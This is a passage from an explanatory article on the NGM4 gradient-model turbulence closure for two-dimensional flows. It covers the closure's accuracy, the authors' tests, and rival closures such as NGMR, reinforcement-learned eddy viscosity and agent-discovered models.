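| 3.1 | 2 | 84% | 98% | over 99% |
| 2 | π | 64% | 91% | 98% |
| 1 (grid limit) | 2π | 13% | 34% | 57% |

NGM4 recovers at least 91 per cent of the average stress for waves at least two filter widths (four grid spacings) long. Its accuracy falls quickly for shorter waves, and at the grid limit even NGM6 recovers little more than half. Recovering 99 per cent there would take eight terms, the last of them a product of eighth derivatives. NGM4 is therefore a good approximation only when most of the structure in the resolved flow is comfortably larger than the grid spacing.

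The stress varies around its average along the wave. NGM4 gets the sign of this variation wrong when s is greater than 2, that is, for waves shorter than about 1.3 filter widths, so it predicts the strongest stress where the true stress is weakest. But the stress varies twice as rapidly as the velocity, and for waves this short the variation is too fine for the grid to represent.

None of these percentages measures the energy transfer, P. In a two-dimensional fluid of constant density, the velocity in a single wave points along the crests. The stress also acts along the crests, but the flow does not stretch the fluid in that direction, so P is zero. Energy transfer requires several waves acting together. The series is also one step less accurate for energy transfer than for stress, because NGM2 contributes nothing to P and the first nonzero contribution comes from the Δ⁴ term. NGM4 therefore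 gives only the leading term of the energy transfer, just as NGM2 gives only the leading term of the stress.

### Which interactions it represents

Jakhar and colleagues report that NGM4 represents the Leonard and cross stresses, and that NGM6 also represents the Reynolds stress. This is because the subgrid velocity u′ is small when the flow is smooth. In one dimension, the series for the filter gives its leading part as −(m/2)ū″, which is proportional to Δ². Each factor of u′ in a stress therefore contributes a factor of Δ².

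The Leonard stress contains only resolved velocities, so it starts at Δ². To the order of NGM4, it is

m(ū′)² + m² [½(ū″)² + ū′ū‴].

The cross stress contains one subgrid velocity and starts at Δ⁴, with the term −m²ū′ū‴. Adding it to the Leonard stress removes the product of first and third derivatives and gives exactly NGM4. The Reynolds stress contains two subgrid velocities and starts at Δ⁶, with the term (m³/4)(ū‴)², which NGM6 includes but NGM4 does not.

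The sine wave gives a similar result. For the four waves in the table, from longest to shortest, the Leonard and cross stresses together make up 99, 98, 89 and 35 per cent of the true stress. NGM4 recovers 99, 98, 91 and 34 per cent of the average. For the shortest wave, at the grid limit, interactions between small eddies account for almost two thirds of the stress, and NGM4 has no term for them. NGM6 includes the leading term for these interactions, but one term is not enough for such a short wave.

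The formula can work without any information about the small eddies because the series uses the known strength of the filter to estimate what the smoothing removed from the waves still on the grid.

NGM6 is more complete than NGM4 but harder to use in a practical model. The force on the flow comes from differentiating the stress once more, so NGM4 needs third derivatives of the velocity and NGM6 needs fourth derivatives. Jakhar and colleagues note that high-order derivatives can be difficult to implement and suggest that NGM4 may be enough in practice, for example in ocean models.

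### Beyond the Boussinesq hypothesis

In 1877 the French physicist Joseph Boussinesq proposed an assumption that still underlies many turbulence closures. In the form that Jakhar and colleagues use, the stress at a point, apart from its pressure-like part, depends only on how fast the resolved flow deforms and rotates the fluid there. Those rates are combinations of the velocity's first derivatives. Eddy-viscosity models and NGM2 satisfy this assumption, but NGM4 does not, because its Δ⁴ term depends on second derivatives.

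For example, the first derivatives at the centre of the stretched jet depend only on a, not on the jet's sharpness, c. A closure that obeys the hypothesis must therefore give the same energy transfer for a sharp jet as for a flow with no jet, but the true transfer is proportional to c².

In two dimensions, the hypothesis allows only the NGM2 pattern and an eddy viscosity, apart from pressure, so any backscatter would require a negative viscosity, which causes instability. NGM4 avoids this by using the curvature of the flow, which first derivatives at a single point cannot describe.

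## How the equation did in the authors' own tests

NGM2 had failed only online, in running simulations, so Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh tested NGM4 and NGM6 both offline and online. They used the same four flows in which they had searched for a closure. Reusing those flows is less risky than it would be with a neural network, because the coefficients come from the filter rather than from fitting to the flows.

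### Four flows and four rivals

Each flow fills a square whose opposite edges join up. Guan, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Online learning of eddy-viscosity and backscattering closures for geophysical turbulence*, write the equation for flows of this type in terms of the vorticity:

∂ω/∂t + (u·∇)ω = (1/Re) ∇²ω − f − rω − βv.

The stirring, f = k_f [cos(k_f x) + cos(k_f y)], is a fixed pattern that pushes some patches of fluid clockwise and others anticlockwise. A larger k_f makes the patches smaller. The drag coefficient r is 0.1, so drag alone would remove about 63 per cent of the spin in ten time units. The last term represents the planet's rotation, where v is the northward velocity and β is the rate at which the Coriolis effect changes with latitude. A parcel that drifts north loses vorticity and one that drifts south gains it, which tends to turn both back. A strong β therefore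 favours east–west jets over round vortices.

Jakhar and colleagues used four flows, with stirring at larger scales in Cases 1 and 2 and at smaller scales in Cases 3 and 4. The main comparisons use LES grids of 128 points a side for the first pair and 512 for the second. The group's other recent work used similar flows. At a Reynolds number of 20,000, Guan, Hassanzadeh and their co-authors stirred the fluid at wavenumber 4 or 25, with β set to 0 or 20. Guan, Amoudruz and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Extreme Events in Multiscale Simulations of Geophysical Turbulence*, added a flow with stirring at wavenumber 10 and a β of 50. All of these flows used a DNS grid of 1,024 points a side. A stirring wave of wavenumber 4 spans 32 points of a 128-point grid, and one of wavenumber 25 spans about 20 points of a 512-point grid, so both grids resolve the stirring comfortably.

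The tests compared the equation with NGM2 and three eddy-viscosity models: Smagorinsky's with a fixed constant of 0.17, and the dynamic versions of Smagorinsky's and Leith's, both clipped to prevent negative viscosity. These are standard choices but not the strongest available. The value 0.17 comes from the theory of three-dimensional turbulence. Guan and colleagues adjusted the constant in eight two-dimensional flows until the energy spectrum of a running LES matched that of the DNS, and got values between 0.10 and 0.12. Friction grows with the square of the constant, so 0.17 gives about twice as much as 0.12.

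In 2014 Malte Jansen and Isaac Held published a closure that, unlike these three, can return energy to the large eddies. It combines friction on the shortest waves with a negative viscosity that returns most of the energy the friction removes. After tuning, the returned share was about 95 per cent, and the simulations matched the DNS vorticity distribution well in seven of the eight flows. The preprint cites this closure but does not test it. Its tests therefore show NGM4 outperforming only the usual eddy viscosities, though it has the advantage of needing no DNS data for tuning.

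### Tests on stored data

In offline tests, the NGM4 stress had a pattern correlation of about 0.99 with the true stress, and both NGM4 and NGM6 reproduced the enstrophy transfer almost perfectly. But averaged over the domain and the four flows, NGM4 gave only about 62 per cent of the true energy transfer and NGM6 about 78 per cent, while NGM2 gave zero.

These figures compare net averages, so NGM4 could reproduce different percentages of the forward transfer and the backscatter and still come to 62 per cent overall. The correlation of P is a better guide to whether the backscatter is in the right places, and both closures also did much better than the other closures tested on that measure.

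The eddy viscosities removed too much energy, and their P correlated negatively with the true P, which means that the pattern of removal was wrong too. Jakhar and colleagues attribute the negative correlation to pure and excessive diffusion, but a closure that only removes energy could still have a positive correlation if it removed the most where the true loss was greatest. These closures remove the most energy where the strain is strongest, and in the test flows the true transfer there tended to be small or in the opposite direction.

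The researchers had chosen NGM4 partly for its energy transfer in these same flows, so the energy results are not a fully independent check. The running simulations were a harder test because the search had not used them.

### Running simulations

NGM2 made the simulation unstable in every flow and on every grid. With NGM4 or NGM6, long simulations remained stable if the grid was fine enough. In 2023, the group named the absent energy transfer as the likely cause of the instability, but lacked this experiment. The result supports that explanation but doesn't isolate energy transfer as the cause, because the Δ⁴ term also changes the stress and the enstrophy transfer of short waves.

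NGM4 and NGM6 most clearly outperformed the eddy viscosities on the vorticity distribution. Simulations with NGM4 and NGM6 matched both its middle and its tails, while those with eddy viscosities had too few strongly spinning patches, especially in Cases 3 and 4, where the stirring acts on small eddies. The tails are a demanding test because extreme values are rare. If vorticity followed a normal distribution, only about one point in 16,000 would lie more than four standard deviations from the mean, or about one point per snapshot on a 128 × 128 grid. Such points barely affect the average energy, and a spectrum can miss them because it measures the strength of each wave but not how the waves line up to make an intense vortex.

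NGM4 and NGM6 also gave better short forecasts of the vorticity field and came closer to the true average kinetic energy and enstrophy. Jakhar and colleagues measured forecast time in units of one over the typical vorticity. A patch of fluid with that vorticity takes about 13 units to turn once.

The closures were harder to tell apart by their spectra. At high wavenumbers, no closure was clearly better than the others at matching the enstrophy spectrum. At low wavenumbers, the simulations with eddy viscosities had too little enstrophy and energy. Jakhar and colleagues attribute these deficits to excessive diffusion.

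The preprint's claim that NGM4 is the first closure to excel both offline and online holds only if "closure" means an explicit formula. The convolutional network that Guan and Hassanzadeh helped develop in 2021 had already done well in both kinds of test, and according to the preprint's introduction, some data-driven closures had met all three of its requirements.

### Why NGM6 did no better

NGM6 transferred more energy offline, but the online tests showed no advantage over NGM4 in either stability or accuracy. The Taylor series suggests one reason. Energy moves between waves in groups of three, whose wavevectors **k**, **p** and **q** add up to zero. For a Gaussian filter, each pair of waves contributes a stress equal to the product of their resolved velocities times a factor such as

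exp(−Δ² **p**·**q**/12) − 1.

Expanding this factor and adding up the work that the three pairs do on the resolved flow gives the energy transfer. In two dimensions the Δ² terms cancel, as they must. The Δ⁴ terms leave a transfer proportional to

(|**k**|² − |**p**|²)(|**p**|² − |**q**|²)(|**q**|² − |**k**|²),

which is zero if two of the waves have the same length, in agreement with Kraichnan's result of 1971. Including the Δ⁶ terms multiplies the NGM4 transfer by

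1 + Δ²(|**k**|² + |**p**|² + |**q**|²)/72.

NGM6 therefore adds only 3 per cent for three waves about eight filter widths long, 10 per cent when they are about four widths long and 41 per cent when they are about two. The measured averages of 62 and 78 per cent differ by about a quarter, which suggests that much of the extra transfer involves waves only a few grid spacings long. Those waves contain little of the energy, and any LES represents them worst.

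The tests of Jansen and Held's closure point to another reason. In four of the eight flows, the tuned closure gave only a third to a half of the true average energy transfer, but Guan and colleagues found that the simulations matched the DNS statistics closely. They also found that the best constants for the closures gave the right enstrophy transfer. If enstrophy matters most for these statistics, NGM4 already supplies nearly all the enstrophy transfer needed, and raising the energy transfer from 62 to 78 per cent would make little difference.

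### The 80 per cent condition

Simulations with NGM4 and NGM6 stay stable only when the LES grid is fine enough to capture more than 80 per cent of the enstrophy in the DNS. This threshold comes from observing the four flows, and nobody has derived it. It fits how the closure works, since the omitted terms of the series become large when much of the enstrophy lies in eddies too small for the grid.

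Jakhar and colleagues say the condition is reminiscent of LES in three dimensions, which typically needs to resolve at least 80 per cent of the kinetic energy. The comparison makes some sense, because enstrophy moves to small scales in two dimensions much as energy does in three. But a rule based on energy would be useless in these flows. In four flows of this type, Guan and colleagues found that 92 to 95 per cent of the kinetic energy was in waves longer than the stirring. With stirring at wavenumber 4, even a grid of eight points a side would resolve those waves and so meet the rule.

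But the two rules differ greatly in how much computing they save. In three dimensions, the energy spectrum falls roughly as k^(−5/3), so the energy beyond a wavenumber k falls as k^(−2/3). If the largest eddies have wavenumber k₀ and the range of sizes is very wide, a grid captures 80 per cent of the energy once it reaches

k = 5^(3/2) k₀ ≈ 11 k₀.

That limit does not move when the Reynolds number rises. A DNS then needs an ever finer grid, but the LES does not.

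In two dimensions, the energy spectrum below the stirring scale falls roughly as k^(−3). Enstrophy at each wavenumber is k² times the energy, so its spectrum falls only as 1/k, which puts the same amount of enstrophy into every halving of eddy size. If this range runs from the stirring wavenumber k_f to a viscous limit k_d, capturing 80 per cent of its enstrophy requires a grid that reaches

k = k_f (k_d/k_f)^0.8.

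The grid must therefore cover four fifths of the halvings between the stirring and the smallest eddies. The table compares how much coarser the LES grid can be, in each direction, than a grid that just reaches the viscous limit:

| Largest eddy size divided by smallest | Three dimensions, 80% of energy | Two dimensions, 80% of enstrophy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 100 | 12 times | 2.5 times |
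| 1,000 | 95 times | 4.0 times |
| 10,000 | about 900 times | 6.3 times |

The estimates in the two-dimensional column are somewhat pessimistic because they leave out the enstrophy of eddies larger than the stirring, which the grid also captures, and because long-lived vortices can make the real spectrum steeper. A practical DNS also uses a finer grid than the bare minimum. But the trend is unfavourable for the most turbulent flows. In the group's other studies, the DNS grid grows from 1,024 to 4,096 points per side as the Reynolds number rises from 20,000 to 300,000, roughly as its square root. By the same estimate, the LES grid would need about three times as many points per side, so the ratio of DNS to LES resolution would grow by a factor of only about 1.3.

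In three dimensions, an LES with an eddy viscosity usually becomes less accurate when the grid is too coarse, whereas a simulation with NGM4 blows up. Jakhar and colleagues call their condition on the grid consistent with the general limitations of LES, but other closures tolerate coarser grids in the same kind of flow. For stirring at wavenumber 4, Guan and colleagues ran stable simulations on a grid with 32 points a side, even at a Reynolds number of 300,000, using a neural network trained by trial and error to adjust Leith's constant. Guan and colleagues, who included all three researchers behind NGM4, also state that closures from equation discovery are unstable at very low resolutions, including some resolutions of practical interest for the atmosphere and ocean.

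### Cyclones, weather and computing cost

The University of Chicago described the results in terms of real weather, saying the equation could "mimic weather patterns", including "predicting extreme events like strong cyclones", with much less computing than a traditional model.

The weather patterns were the jets and vortices of the four idealised flows. The simulations could not represent the condensation of water vapour in rising air, which gives a real tropical cyclone its energy. The preprint puts "extreme weather" in quotation marks and defines it as the tails of the vorticity distribution in a prototype of the atmosphere.

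The link with cyclones is an analogy, though a reasonable one. Guan and colleagues explain that strong positive vorticity corresponds to a low-pressure system and strong negative vorticity to a high-pressure one, and unusually intense systems of either kind can cause extreme weather. The word "predicting" is more misleading, because the long simulations did not forecast when or where a particular vortex would form. They reproduced how often intense vortices occur, which is the kind of information a climate projection needs. The short forecasts did follow individual eddies, but the tests covered the whole vorticity field and did not single out the strongest vortices.

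Neither the university's account nor the main text of the preprint gives a measured running time for the claim about computing, but the grid sizes allow a rough estimate. If the DNS uses 1,024 points a side, as in the similar flows at a Reynolds number of 20,000, a grid with 128 a side has 1/64 as many points and one with 512 has a quarter as many. The LES in those studies also took time steps ten times longer. LES would then need 640 times fewer grid-point updates on the coarser grid and 40 times fewer on the finer one, before counting the work of evaluating the closure.

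That saving is relative to DNS, and any closure on the same grid would give most of it. NGM4 takes somewhat more computation per step than Smagorinsky's formula. Given ∇·ū = 0, it needs seven different velocity derivatives at every grid point, while Smagorinsky's needs only the two independent components of the strain rate. An eddy-viscosity closure can also run on grids where NGM4 is unstable. NGM4's advantage over the older closures in these tests is greater accuracy on a fairly fine grid.

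## 2025 and 2026: independent tests and rival models

In November 2025, two months after the Chicago preprint, a group at the Georgia Institute of Technology released the results of its own search for a closure in two-dimensional turbulence. In *Data-driven modeling of multiscale phenomena with applications to fluid turbulence*, Choi, Ugliotti and colleagues (2026) found both terms of NGM4 using a different algorithm and different simulations, but concluded that an accurate closure needs more than those two terms. In *Physics-informed data-driven inference of an interpretable equivariant LES model*, Ugliotti, Choi and colleagues (2026) then tested NGM4 in running simulations. They got much worse results than the Chicago researchers had, and found that NGM4 became unstable at high Reynolds numbers without added damping.

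### A search built around symmetry

Both papers use an algorithm called SPIDER ("sparse physics-informed discovery of empirical relations"). Daniel Gurevich, Roman Grigoriev and two colleagues introduced it in *Learning fluid physics from highly turbulent data using sparse physics-informed discovery* (2021). Gurevich and Grigoriev also worked on the two Georgia Tech papers.

The laws of fluid motion do not depend on how the coordinate axes are oriented. The Chicago regression fitted each stress component separately and did not enforce this symmetry, but SPIDER builds it into its list of candidates. A two-dimensional stress splits into a pressure-like part, which stays the same when the axes rotate, and a remainder whose two components mix with each other. SPIDER has a separate library for each part, and every candidate is a complete expression such as (∂ū_i/∂x_k)(∂ū_j/∂x_k), with a single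 coefficient. Fitting NGM4 this way takes four coefficients, while the Chicago search needed 15.

SPIDER also avoids comparing the two sides of an equation at single points, because numerical derivatives amplify small errors. It multiplies each candidate by a smooth weight w that fades to zero at the edge of a small region, and integrates over the region. For a single field a, integration by parts gives

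∫ w (∂a/∂x) dx = −∫ a (∂w/∂x) dx.

The derivative now acts on w, which the user chose and knows exactly. If a term is a product of derivatives, the method can remove only some of them from the data. Each region supplies one linear equation for the unknown coefficients, and the user then runs a sparse regression to find a short combination of candidate terms that fits all the regions.

The data came from three kinds of flow. F1 had many small vortices and began from turbulence stirred at wavenumber 32. F2 continued F1 without stirring until a few large vortices dominated. F3 began from turbulence stirred at wavenumber 4. Choi and colleagues let each flow evolve unstirred at three viscosities for about one turnover time, roughly the time a typical eddy takes to turn. The DNS grids had 2,048 or 4,096 points a side. The researchers smoothed the data with a Gaussian filter, then removed the waves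 too short for the coarse grid to represent. They stress that the second step is essential because smoothing alone makes almost any test too easy.

### The same two terms, and then nothing

The first regression returned NGM2 for all nine simulations. Choi and colleagues compared the fitted coefficient across filter widths and identified it as Δ²/12. They then subtracted NGM2 from the true stress and ran the regression on the remainder. The second regression returned the product of second derivatives, with the coefficient Δ⁴/288.

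Subtracting NGM2 mattered because the Δ⁴ term is much smaller than NGM2. When the filter was narrow, a single regression on the whole stress usually left the Δ⁴ term out. The researchers never used the energy transfer to select a term, which confirms that the Δ⁴ term can be found from the stress alone.

A third regression, on what remained after subtracting both terms, produced no short formula that held reliably. The Chicago search had included a third term, the product of third derivatives in NGM6. Ugliotti and colleagues argue that such high-order terms soon become meaningless on a coarse grid, and note that NGM6 performed no better than NGM4 in the Chicago simulations. But in offline tests NGM6 had supplied more of the missing energy transfer than NGM4, so the third term did contain useful information in the Chicago flows.

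### An equation for the remaining stress

The Georgia Tech researchers concluded that the resolved velocity and pressure at a given moment do not contain enough information to determine the rest of the stress. They therefore made the rest a new variable, R_ij, which the simulation carries along with the velocity:

τ_ij = NGM4 stress + R_ij.

NGM4 approximates the Leonard and cross stresses, so they interpreted R as the Reynolds stress. R is close to the Reynolds stress but not exactly equal to it. In one dimension, the leading term of the Reynolds stress is 1.5 times the leading term that NGM4 omits.

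The new variable needs an equation of its own. SPIDER searched for one among combinations of R, the resolved velocity and the pressure, and found

∂R_ij/∂t + ū_k ∂R_ij/∂x_k = R_ik ∂ū_j/∂x_k + R_jk ∂ū_i/∂x_k + ν∇²R_ij − αI R_ij.

The resulting model is NGMR. The left side gives the change in R at a fixed point and its transport by the resolved flow. The first two terms on the right describe how the flow stretches and turns the small structures that produce the stress. The next term represents ordinary viscosity, ν. The last makes R decay at a rate set by the local velocity gradients, with I = √(|S|² + ω̄²), so R decays fastest where the flow deforms or spins fastest. Because R depends on the fluid's history, NGMR has memory, which NGM4 lacks.

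In the standard equations for Reynolds stresses in three dimensions, the stretching terms have the opposite sign. The sign is positive here because, in two-dimensional flow without viscosity, the fluid carries lines of equal vorticity along with it. When the flow stretches such a line, neighbouring lines move closer together and the vorticity gradient steepens. The leading part of R is a product of derivatives of that gradient, so stretching tends to increase that part.

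Ugliotti and colleagues could derive the transport, stretching and viscous terms from the Taylor series, with the same coefficients. As with NGM4, the regression had found terms that could be derived by hand. The decay term, however, replaces a group of terms that could be written using R and the resolved velocity only with high-order derivatives, which caused numerical problems. In the first paper its rate was ½|S|, which leaves out the spin. In the second paper the fitted value of α ranged from 0.1 to 0.25 between flows, and the researchers chose 0.25. They call the fit "far from perfect" and say this term is the main limit on the model's accuracy.

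The equation had another defect. Every term is proportional to R, so doubling R everywhere gives an equally valid solution, and nothing keeps R from dying out or growing without limit. Ugliotti and colleagues repaired this by separating R into its sum of diagonal entries, K, and a remainder. They calculated K from the resolved flow,

K = (Δ⁶/6,912)(∂∇²ū_i/∂x_m)(∂∇²ū_i/∂x_m),

and K then enters the equation for the remainder as a source, K S_ij, which ties its size to that of the resolved flow. K itself acts only as a pressure, so errors in it do not directly affect the energy transfer.

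### Offline: a good stress and too little energy transfer

The Georgia Tech group compared closures using a score that, unlike the pattern correlation, also penalises errors in size. A prediction with the right pattern but half the right size scores 50 per cent. The table shows results from Choi and colleagues for a filter width of 1/64 of the domain, chosen because it is close to the size of the vortices in F1. The Reynolds number here is based on the width of the whole domain.

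| Flow | Reynolds number | NGM4, stress | NGM4, local energy transfer | NGM4, share of mean energy transfer | NGMR, local energy transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, many small vortices | 20,000 | 98% | 83% | 59% | 97% |
| F2, few large vortices | 20,000 | 99.9% | 91% | 70% | 98% |
| F3, large-scale flow | 300,000 | over 99.9% | 99% | 82% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 2 million | 95% | 72% | 46% | 97% |
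| F2 | 2 million | 99.9% | 83% | 61% | 97% |
| F3 | 30 million | over 99.9% | 94% | 56% | 99% |

These results agree with those of the Chicago group, Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh, who had found that NGM4 supplied 62 per cent of the mean energy transfer, in the middle of this range. Ugliotti and colleagues describe the shortfall as up to 50 per cent and trace it to the three parts of the stress. The Leonard stress makes up most of τ but contributes almost nothing to the mean energy transfer at any filter width. The cross stress contributes most of the transfer when the filter is narrow, and the Reynolds stress, which NGM4 omits, contributes more as the filter widens.

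The comparison favours NGMR, because Choi and colleagues gave it the true Reynolds stress, calculated from the DNS. The last column therefore measures the accuracy of NGM4 with a perfect correction, not how well the new equation predicts R. Even then, NGMR overshot the mean transfer in F2, at about 104 per cent, perhaps because the Reynolds stress is a little larger than the stress NGM4 leaves out. In a separate test, the equation for R was very accurate when the filter was much narrower than the vortices, but became less accurate as the two sizes approached each other.

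### Running simulations

Ugliotti and colleagues compared NGMR and NGM4 with three older closures: the dynamic Smagorinsky model, the similarity model, and the dynamic mixed model, which adds the first two together. The similarity model filters the resolved velocity a second time and uses only the Leonard stress. The researchers clipped the eddy viscosities to keep them positive, as is usual.

They began with decaying turbulence, using 12 starting states at each of two viscosities. The Reynolds numbers, as this paper defines them, were 20,000 and 2 million. The DNS grids had 2,048 and 8,192 points per side, and the LES grids had 128 and 256. Simulations with the eddy viscosities lost energy too fast. NGM4 and the similarity model did better, but only NGMR followed both the mean energy transfer and the backscatter throughout. At the higher Reynolds number, the vortices eventually merged into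 a single pair and the backscatter in the DNS almost vanished, but the closures other than NGMR that could produce backscatter kept producing it.

NGMR's forecasts also matched the DNS for much longer than those of the other closures. At the lower Reynolds number, its vorticity field stayed almost perfectly correlated with the DNS for about 180 turnover times, while the correlation for every other closure began to fall immediately. At the higher Reynolds number, NGMR remained strongly correlated for up to 250 turnover times, while the others lost all correlation after about 80. Such long forecasts are possible partly because a few large vortices in a decaying flow are far more predictable than stirred turbulence. NGMR also started with an advantage because the researchers calculated its initial R from the DNS, which would not be available in a practical simulation. They acknowledge that this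 choice matters over short times.

Long-term statistics do not depend on the starting value of R. In a stirred flow called F5, starting with R equal to zero gave the same results as starting with the true value. F5 was also the most demanding comparison. It had a Reynolds number of 500,000 and was stirred at wavenumber 32 in each direction, which sent energy to larger eddies and enstrophy to smaller ones. The DNS grid had 8,192 points a side, and the LES grid had 512.

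Here NGM4 reproduced the energy spectrum well at scales larger than that of the stirring, but at smaller scales it and the similarity model were the least accurate of the five closures. The eddy-viscosity models fit the centre of the vorticity distribution, where most of the fluid is, but not the tails. NGM4 fit the tails better but did not fit the centre. It also gave about the right amount of backscatter but far too little forward transfer, so too little energy left the resolved flow. NGMR came closest to the DNS on all of these measures.

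Tests on another stirred flow, F4, showed how coarse a grid NGMR can handle. F4 was stirred at wavenumber 4 and had a Reynolds number of 2 million. NGMR gave an accurate energy spectrum on a grid with 256 points a side and a good vorticity distribution on one with 128, but both became worse on coarser grids.

Solving the extra equation adds a moderate amount of computing time. On grids with 128 to 1,024 points a side, NGMR ran about twice as fast as the dynamic Smagorinsky and dynamic mixed models, which apply a second filter at every step. Ugliotti and colleagues give its speed relative to NGM4 as "≈ 0.5 times slower", which could mean that it runs at half the speed or takes 50% longer. They used simple, unoptimised code for every closure.

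### Why the two groups disagree

Jakhar and colleagues had reported that simulations with NGM4 closely matched the centre and the tails of the vorticity distribution. Ugliotti and colleagues attribute the difference largely to easier test conditions in Chicago, where the Reynolds number was lower and the filter was narrower relative to the structures in the flow.

Their argument rests on the Reynolds number at the filter scale, Re_Δ. In an LES, viscosity removes energy from the resolved flow at the rate 2ν S_ij S_ij, and the closure removes it at the rate P. Re_Δ is P divided by the viscous rate. When it is well below 1, viscosity removes most of the energy, which can hide errors in the closure. When it is well above 1, as in the atmosphere and ocean, the simulation depends on the closure. Choi and colleagues found that the energy transfer grows as Δ⁴ when the filter is narrow, so halving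 the filter width cuts Re_Δ by a factor of about 16.

The ordinary Reynolds number is a poor basis for comparing the two groups. The Chicago papers define it as one over the dimensionless viscosity, while the two Georgia Tech papers give different values, 200,000 and 20,000, for decaying flow at the same viscosity.

The two groups also set the filter width differently, but their conventions are nearly equivalent. The Chicago group sets Δ to two grid spacings and the Georgia Tech group to three, which makes the Georgia Tech Δ⁴ term about five times larger on the same grid. However, the Georgia Tech solver discards the shortest third of the waves on the grid, a standard precaution against numerical error, so the shortest wave it keeps along either axis is three grid spacings long. The shortest wave along either axis is therefore one filter width long in both set-ups, and the Taylor series has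 to represent the same range of waves relative to the filter width.

The Chicago flows and F5 differ in the size of the stirring relative to the filter. If the Chicago flows were stirred at wavenumbers 4 and 25, as in the group's similar studies, one wavelength of the stirring spanned 16 filter widths in the first pair of flows and about 10 in the second. In F5 it spanned about four. This supports the claim that Chicago used a relatively narrow filter.

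The claim about Re_Δ is harder to confirm. Ugliotti and colleagues say Re_Δ was well below 1 in the original NGM4 tests but give no figure. If the Chicago DNS grids had 1,024 points a side, the filter was 16 DNS spacings wide in the first pair and only four in the second. Four spacings is close to the sizes that viscosity smooths away, so the closure probably had more unresolved motion to represent in the first pair.

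Stability is a separate question from accuracy. Ugliotti and colleagues found that NGM4 without added damping became unstable when Re_Δ was well above 1. The same happened to a neural-network closure from 2021 whose original tests had shown no such problem. NGMR needed help as well. Without damping it ran stably, but energy piled up in the shortest waves. The researchers therefore added a term to the velocity equation,

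(Δ⁵/20,736)(R_ij R_ij)^(1/4) ∇⁶ū_i,

where R now excludes its pressure-like part, and a similar term to the equation for R. Six derivatives make the damping 64 times stronger for a wave half as long, so it affects the large eddies very little. The researchers did not test how much their results depend on the size or form of these terms.

NGM4 has no R, so it cannot use that damping term as it stands, and Ugliotti and colleagues do not state what damping they gave it instead. Its errors at small sizes, where damping acts most strongly, could therefore come partly from this choice. A fairer test would give both models the same damping and vary its strength.

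The results may also conflict with the Chicago rule that NGM4 is stable if the grid captures more than 80 per cent of the enstrophy. In F5, the energy spectrum fell roughly as k^(−1.91) at scales larger than that of the stirring and k^(−4.06) at smaller ones. Judging by the corresponding enstrophy spectrum, the LES, which kept waves up to a wavenumber of about 171, captured nearly 90 per cent of the enstrophy. Ugliotti and colleagues do not specify which flows made undamped NGM4 unstable. If F5 was one of them, capturing more than 80 per cent of the enstrophy does not guarantee stability at high Reynolds numbers.

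As of early December 2026, the Chicago researchers do not appear to have published a reply. The two sets of results can both be correct, since NGM4 may run well without added damping as long as viscosity still provides some.

### Learning from the spectrum

In March 2026 the Chicago researchers, with colleagues at Harvard, presented a different kind of closure. Guan and colleagues kept Leith's eddy viscosity and used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to choose the viscosity's constant while the simulation runs. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward.

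At evenly spaced points on the grid, the network sets the value of c, which replaces C_L³ in Leith's formula. Its only input is the enstrophy spectrum of the running LES. It chooses new values every ten time steps, and the program interpolates them between the points. The reward is

r = 1 / ‖log Z_DNS(k) − log Z_LES(k)‖²,

where Z is the enstrophy at each wavenumber. The reward is high when the two spectra agree, and the logarithm gives a tenfold error in a weak wave as much importance as one in a strong wave. The training never uses the true subgrid stress, so it avoids the problem of which stress is the true one. It also needs very little data: five snapshots from a short DNS were enough for the target spectrum.

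| Reynolds number | Stirring wavenumber | Coriolis gradient β | DNS points per side | LES points per side | Reduction in grid-point updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 4 | 0 | 1,024 | 32 | 10,240 times |
| 20,000 | 4 | 20 | 1,024 | 32 | 10,240 times |
| 20,000 | 10 | 50 | 1,024 | 128 | 640 times |
| 20,000 | 25 | 0 | 1,024 | 256 | 160 times |
| 300,000 | 4 | 0 | 4,096 | 32 | 163,840 times |

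In the first three flows, the simulated vorticity distribution matched the DNS to within its uncertainty, even in the tails. In the fourth, it did not match everywhere but was closer than those from the dynamic Smagorinsky and Leith models. Those two models produced too few extreme values because clipping made them remove too much enstrophy. The trained network sometimes produced negative values of c, which return energy to the large eddies, but the simulations remained stable.

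Guan and colleagues trained the network on the first flow and used it unchanged in the last, where the Reynolds number is 15 times higher. This step is easier than it sounds because the network's input is nearly the same in both flows. A grid with 32 points a side represents only the largest eddies, whose spectrum is almost the same in both flows. All the extra eddies at the higher Reynolds number are too small for the LES to represent.

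Guan and colleagues did not test their closure directly against NGM4. They compared only resolution, noting that in flows stirred at large scales their closure used 32 grid points a side, while the published NGM4 results used 128. Their trained closure responds to the spectrum of the whole domain, and adding local information about the flow did not improve it. Like any eddy viscosity, it gets the local pattern of the stress wrong, whereas NGM4 reproduces it. This error may not matter for long-term statistics on a very coarse grid, but a user who needs the right forces in the right places would have more reason to choose NGM4, if the grid is fine enough.

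### Other routes

NGMR is not the only recent closure to add a variable for the unresolved eddies. Chekroun and McWilliams (2026), in *A Symplectic Theory of Turbulence Closure*, coupled the resolved vorticity to a hidden random field r. The two fields together produce an additional current that carries the vorticity around:

ψ_sgs = ½γ (∂ω̄/∂x ∂r/∂y − ∂ω̄/∂y ∂r/∂x),

where ψ_sgs is the streamfunction of that current and γ sets its strength. The current vanishes where the gradients of the two fields line up. It can fold and stretch patches of vorticity but cannot create any. The exchange also conserves the total of ½(ω̄² + r²) over the domain, which Chekroun and McWilliams use to prove that the solutions remain bounded. They criticise gradient models for having no such guarantee and cite cases in which those models added spurious energy until the simulation failed.

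NGM4 lacks a guarantee of this kind, and Eyink raised a similar worry in 2006. But a proof that solutions stay bounded does not show that they are accurate, and the practical evidence for the new closure is still limited. The simulation Chekroun and McWilliams describe in most detail used a 64 × 64 grid and ran for ten turnover times, with γ calibrated against filtered DNS. It preserved the jets and the enstrophy spectrum over that period.

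In November 2026, *Gradient-Aware AI Agents for Autonomous Turbulence Model Discovery via Differentiable CFD* described AI agents that search for closures by themselves, including in two-dimensional turbulence. When the agents could use only explicit formulas, their best closure was Smagorinsky's, from 1963. Without that restriction, it was a modified version of Leith's, and when they could use only neural networks, it was a convolutional network. All three removed most of the energy that had built up in short waves and followed the reference spectrum up to a wavenumber of about 25, with some excess at higher wavenumbers.

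The agents had optimised for the spectrum, but the spectrum did not show that two of the closures produced different distributions of vorticity gradients.

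## 2026: from idealised flows towards ocean and atmosphere models

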